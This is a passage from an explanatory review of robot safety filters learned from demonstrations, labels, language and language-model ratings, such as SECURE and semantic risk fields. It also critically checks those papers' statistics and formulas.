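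Römer and colleagues took their limits from an international standard for robots that work near people, which allows contact if the robot's energy is below thresholds for pain and injury. Their guarantee also assumes a maximum speed for the person, and if that speed is set too low, the error may go unnoticed until someone exceeds it.

Some limits are hard to write as a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trained a filter on images that people had labelled to show when a robot had spilled sweets from an open bag. The filter could stop both a human operator and a learned policy from lifting the bag too sharply. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compared three filters on a similar task with a real robot. All three prevented spills, but two made the robot worse at the task. This approach needs examples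 of failure, which are practical to collect for spilled sweets but should not be collected for injuries, such as a robot cutting a person.

### SECURE: showing a robot where danger begins

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, ask people to demonstrate states just short of danger. For a robot with a knife, a person holds an arm as close to the blade as they would ever want it to get. Their method, SECURE, trains a control barrier function h like the one described earlier, using states from the task demonstrations as safe examples and these "near-dangerous" states as unsafe ones. The near-dangerous states have to surround the danger, so that the robot cannot reach it without passing through them.

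The barrier also limits how quickly the robot may approach. The condition is

(h(next state) − h(present state)) / Δt + α(h(present state)) ≥ 0,

where Δt is the time between the states and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose h is the distance from knife to arm in centimetres, minus 10, and α(h) = 2h. At 30 centimetres, the knife may approach at up to 40 centimetres per second. At 11 centimetres the limit is 2, and at 10 the knife may not come any closer.

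SECURE uses this condition as a run-time filter. It samples a batch of actions from the learned policy, discards the unsafe ones and averages the rest, which tends to preserve the learned behavior. If too few actions are safe, it samples more widely. SECURE therefore needs a model of how the robot moves, in addition to the demonstrations and the near-dangerous states.

The group had first added a barrier term to the training loss as a penalty. In Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022), *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, this cut collisions by 15% to 49% in three simulated settings, but many remained. The 2024 paper compared the approaches in a game where a car had to avoid 16 others. Danger remained in 78% of runs when the policy and barrier were trained together, compared with 3% when SECURE learned the barrier first and used it as a filter.

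In the knife test, a real robot cut food while a person's arm got in the way. The researchers supplied 450 safe and 450 near-dangerous states. Each method had ten attempts:

| Method | Task completed | Contact with the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 7 | 10 |
| Adversarial IRL | 8 | 10 |
| SECURE | 9 | 0 |

The improvement in safety is large. The paper's 12.5% improvement in task completion over adversarial IRL amounts to one extra success in ten attempts. With no contacts in ten attempts, the true contact rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The other two methods did not receive the near-dangerous states, so the comparison mainly shows the value of that information.

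### Can ordinary users supply the limit?

Twelve participants taught a robot to serve coffee. The researchers replayed each participant's demonstration, paused it at four points, and asked the participant to show safe and unsafe arm positions and cup angles. This took less than an hour per person. Each participant later reached for a book while the robot put down the coffee.

The study compared barriers trained on one person's data with barriers trained on everyone's, and did the same for the policies. A shared policy with a personal barrier scored highest, at 35.4 out of 42 for safety and 36.4 out of 42 for perceived safety, but the differences were not statistically significant. One participant described a personal barrier as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone", while another found the shared barrier too cautious. Every condition used SECURE, so the study did not test whether people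 felt safer with the filter than without it.

These participants could notice a badly placed barrier because they were working beside the robot, but they would not have noticed an error about a situation that never came up. In a simulated problem with a known answer, the learned barrier classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe, even though its training labels were correct.

Yang and colleagues also report strong performance with up to half the labels wrong. If the errors were random and equally likely for safe and unsafe states, then with half the labels wrong, the labels would contain no information about which states were safe. So either the test used a milder kind of error, or the barrier's accuracy mattered less than it seems.

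SECURE also assumes that every state in the task demonstrations is safe, and the researchers acknowledge that some dangers, such as those on the road, are too risky to approach. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no near-dangerous examples. The method treats the expert's states as safe and the learner's states during training as unsafe, and fits a barrier between the two. This resembles inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations, and it can likewise forbid harmless behaviour that the expert never showed.

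The methods were trained in simulation and then tested in 20 runs each with a real wheeled robot among obstacles. Neither version with a barrier hit anything, but the one that planned ahead reached the goal 13 times and the one that used a learned policy reached it only once, a difference that collision counts alone would not show. Without barriers, the same two methods never reached the goal and had 6 and 10 collisions, respectively.

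### Stating the limit when the robot is already trained

Other filters let the user change the rule without retraining. *AnySafe* (2025) takes an image of the outcome to avoid, and its tests included a real robot arm sweeping objects across a table. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use a sentence instead, such as an instruction not to touch a particular object. They found that adding the sentence to a robot policy's ordinary instructions could have little effect on its actions, so they enforce it with a separate filter.

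The filter reduced violations in simulated tasks and transferred partially to limits that were not in its training. Training it still requires a way to judge whether a state breaks the stated limit, so Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models, which process images and text together, as judges. They drew the test images from 5,000 simulated runs, 88.6% of which contained a violation. Violations would be much rarer in normal use, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

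### Combining a language model's ratings with human videos

People keep a cup of water further from a laptop than from a cushion, but few would think to write this down. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne et al., 2025) estimates such distances from two sources. The prior comes from ChatGPT 5, which rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The likelihood comes from seven short videos of one person moving objects safely around other objects.

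For two objects a distance d apart, the *viability* is

P(distance below d | safe, objects) × P(safe | objects).

The first factor comes from how often the objects were closer than d in the videos. Risk falls as viability rises. To keep a poor rating from ruling out everything, the method replaces the prior p with 1 − e^(−0.5d)(1 − p), where d is in metres.

Suppose the prior for a cup and a laptop is 0.2, and the person held them less than 20 centimetres apart 5% of the time and less than 50 centimetres apart 60% of the time. The adjusted priors are 0.28 and 0.38, so the viabilities are 0.014 and 0.23. In the robot tests, the planner required a viability of at least 0.1, so the closest it would let the cup get to the laptop is somewhere between 20 and 50 centimetres.

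A full application of Bayes' rule would also divide by how often the objects are less than d apart in general, including in unsafe situations. This frequency cannot be estimated from the safe videos, so Chen and colleagues assume it is the same for all pairs of objects and leave it out. They prove that rankings are still correct between pairs at the same distance, or between distances for the same pair. But a planner may have to compare different pairs at different distances, and those rankings can be wrong. Suppose objects in general are within 20 centimetres of each other 20% of the time and within 50 centimetres 60% of the time. A pair with a 90% chance of being safe within 20 centimetres then has a viability of 0.18, lower than the 0.30 of another pair with only a 50% chance of being safe within 50 centimetres.

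### How well the risk estimates matched people's judgements

For each of two scenes, seventeen people ranked five videos of a moving cup by risk. Chen and colleagues report that their risk model's rankings matched people's on the most and least risky video in both scenes. Rankings from ChatGPT and Gemini matched less consistently, but those models received only the first and last image of each video, while the risk model received 20 images.

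One of those four matches is doubtful. According to the appendix, the risk model chose the shelf with stationery as the safest. But the scores reported for ChatGPT and Gemini can be right only if people chose the shelf with a notepad. If they did, the model matched people on three of the four choices.

In the more substantial robot tests, 14 people rated how risky the movements were in 16 real scenarios, giving 224 ratings per method. The risk model's movements received the best rating 134 times, compared with 62 for a human operator's and 13 and 14 for those of two learned policies. The model's movements received one of the top two ratings 196 times, compared with 191 for the human's.

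The learned policies had only about 30 demonstrations and no explicit safety distance, whereas the risk model was used with a conventional planner that kept a safety distance. Testing the same planner with a fixed distance for every object would have shown how much the risk estimates contributed. The raters judged how risky a movement looked, so their ratings would not reveal an error they shared with ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave a reason for each of its own ratings, which a designer could check, but 60,000 reasons are too many for most people to read.

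### Defining safety without naming a danger

In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) propose a task-independent definition of an *execution guarantee*. A policy has this guarantee in a region if it achieves its highest attainable success rate when it starts there. To find such a region, they look for states where the robot's camera can see the goal and the view resembles those in the demonstrations. A filter then changes the policy's actions as little as possible to keep the robot in the region.

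The score for each state is the product of a visibility score and a familiarity score. (Neither is ever negative, so the printed rule of accepting scores of at least 0 would accept every state. A working version must subtract a threshold. The printed condition for the filter also has the wrong sign, since at the boundary it stops the robot from moving inwards.)

In a real candy-sorting task, the filter raised one policy's success rate from about 60% to 86%. With an unfamiliar starting position and new distracting objects, it raised the rate from 42% to 84%. Results in simulation were similar. Some attempts still failed with the filter, so a clear, familiar view does not guarantee success. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not model whether the robot can grasp the object.

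Here the researchers supplied the definition, and the demonstrations and the policy's vision system determined the region. Task failures would reveal a badly chosen region, but not harm that doesn't interfere with the task. A robot that put every candy in the bin but knocked over a glass each time would still meet the definition.
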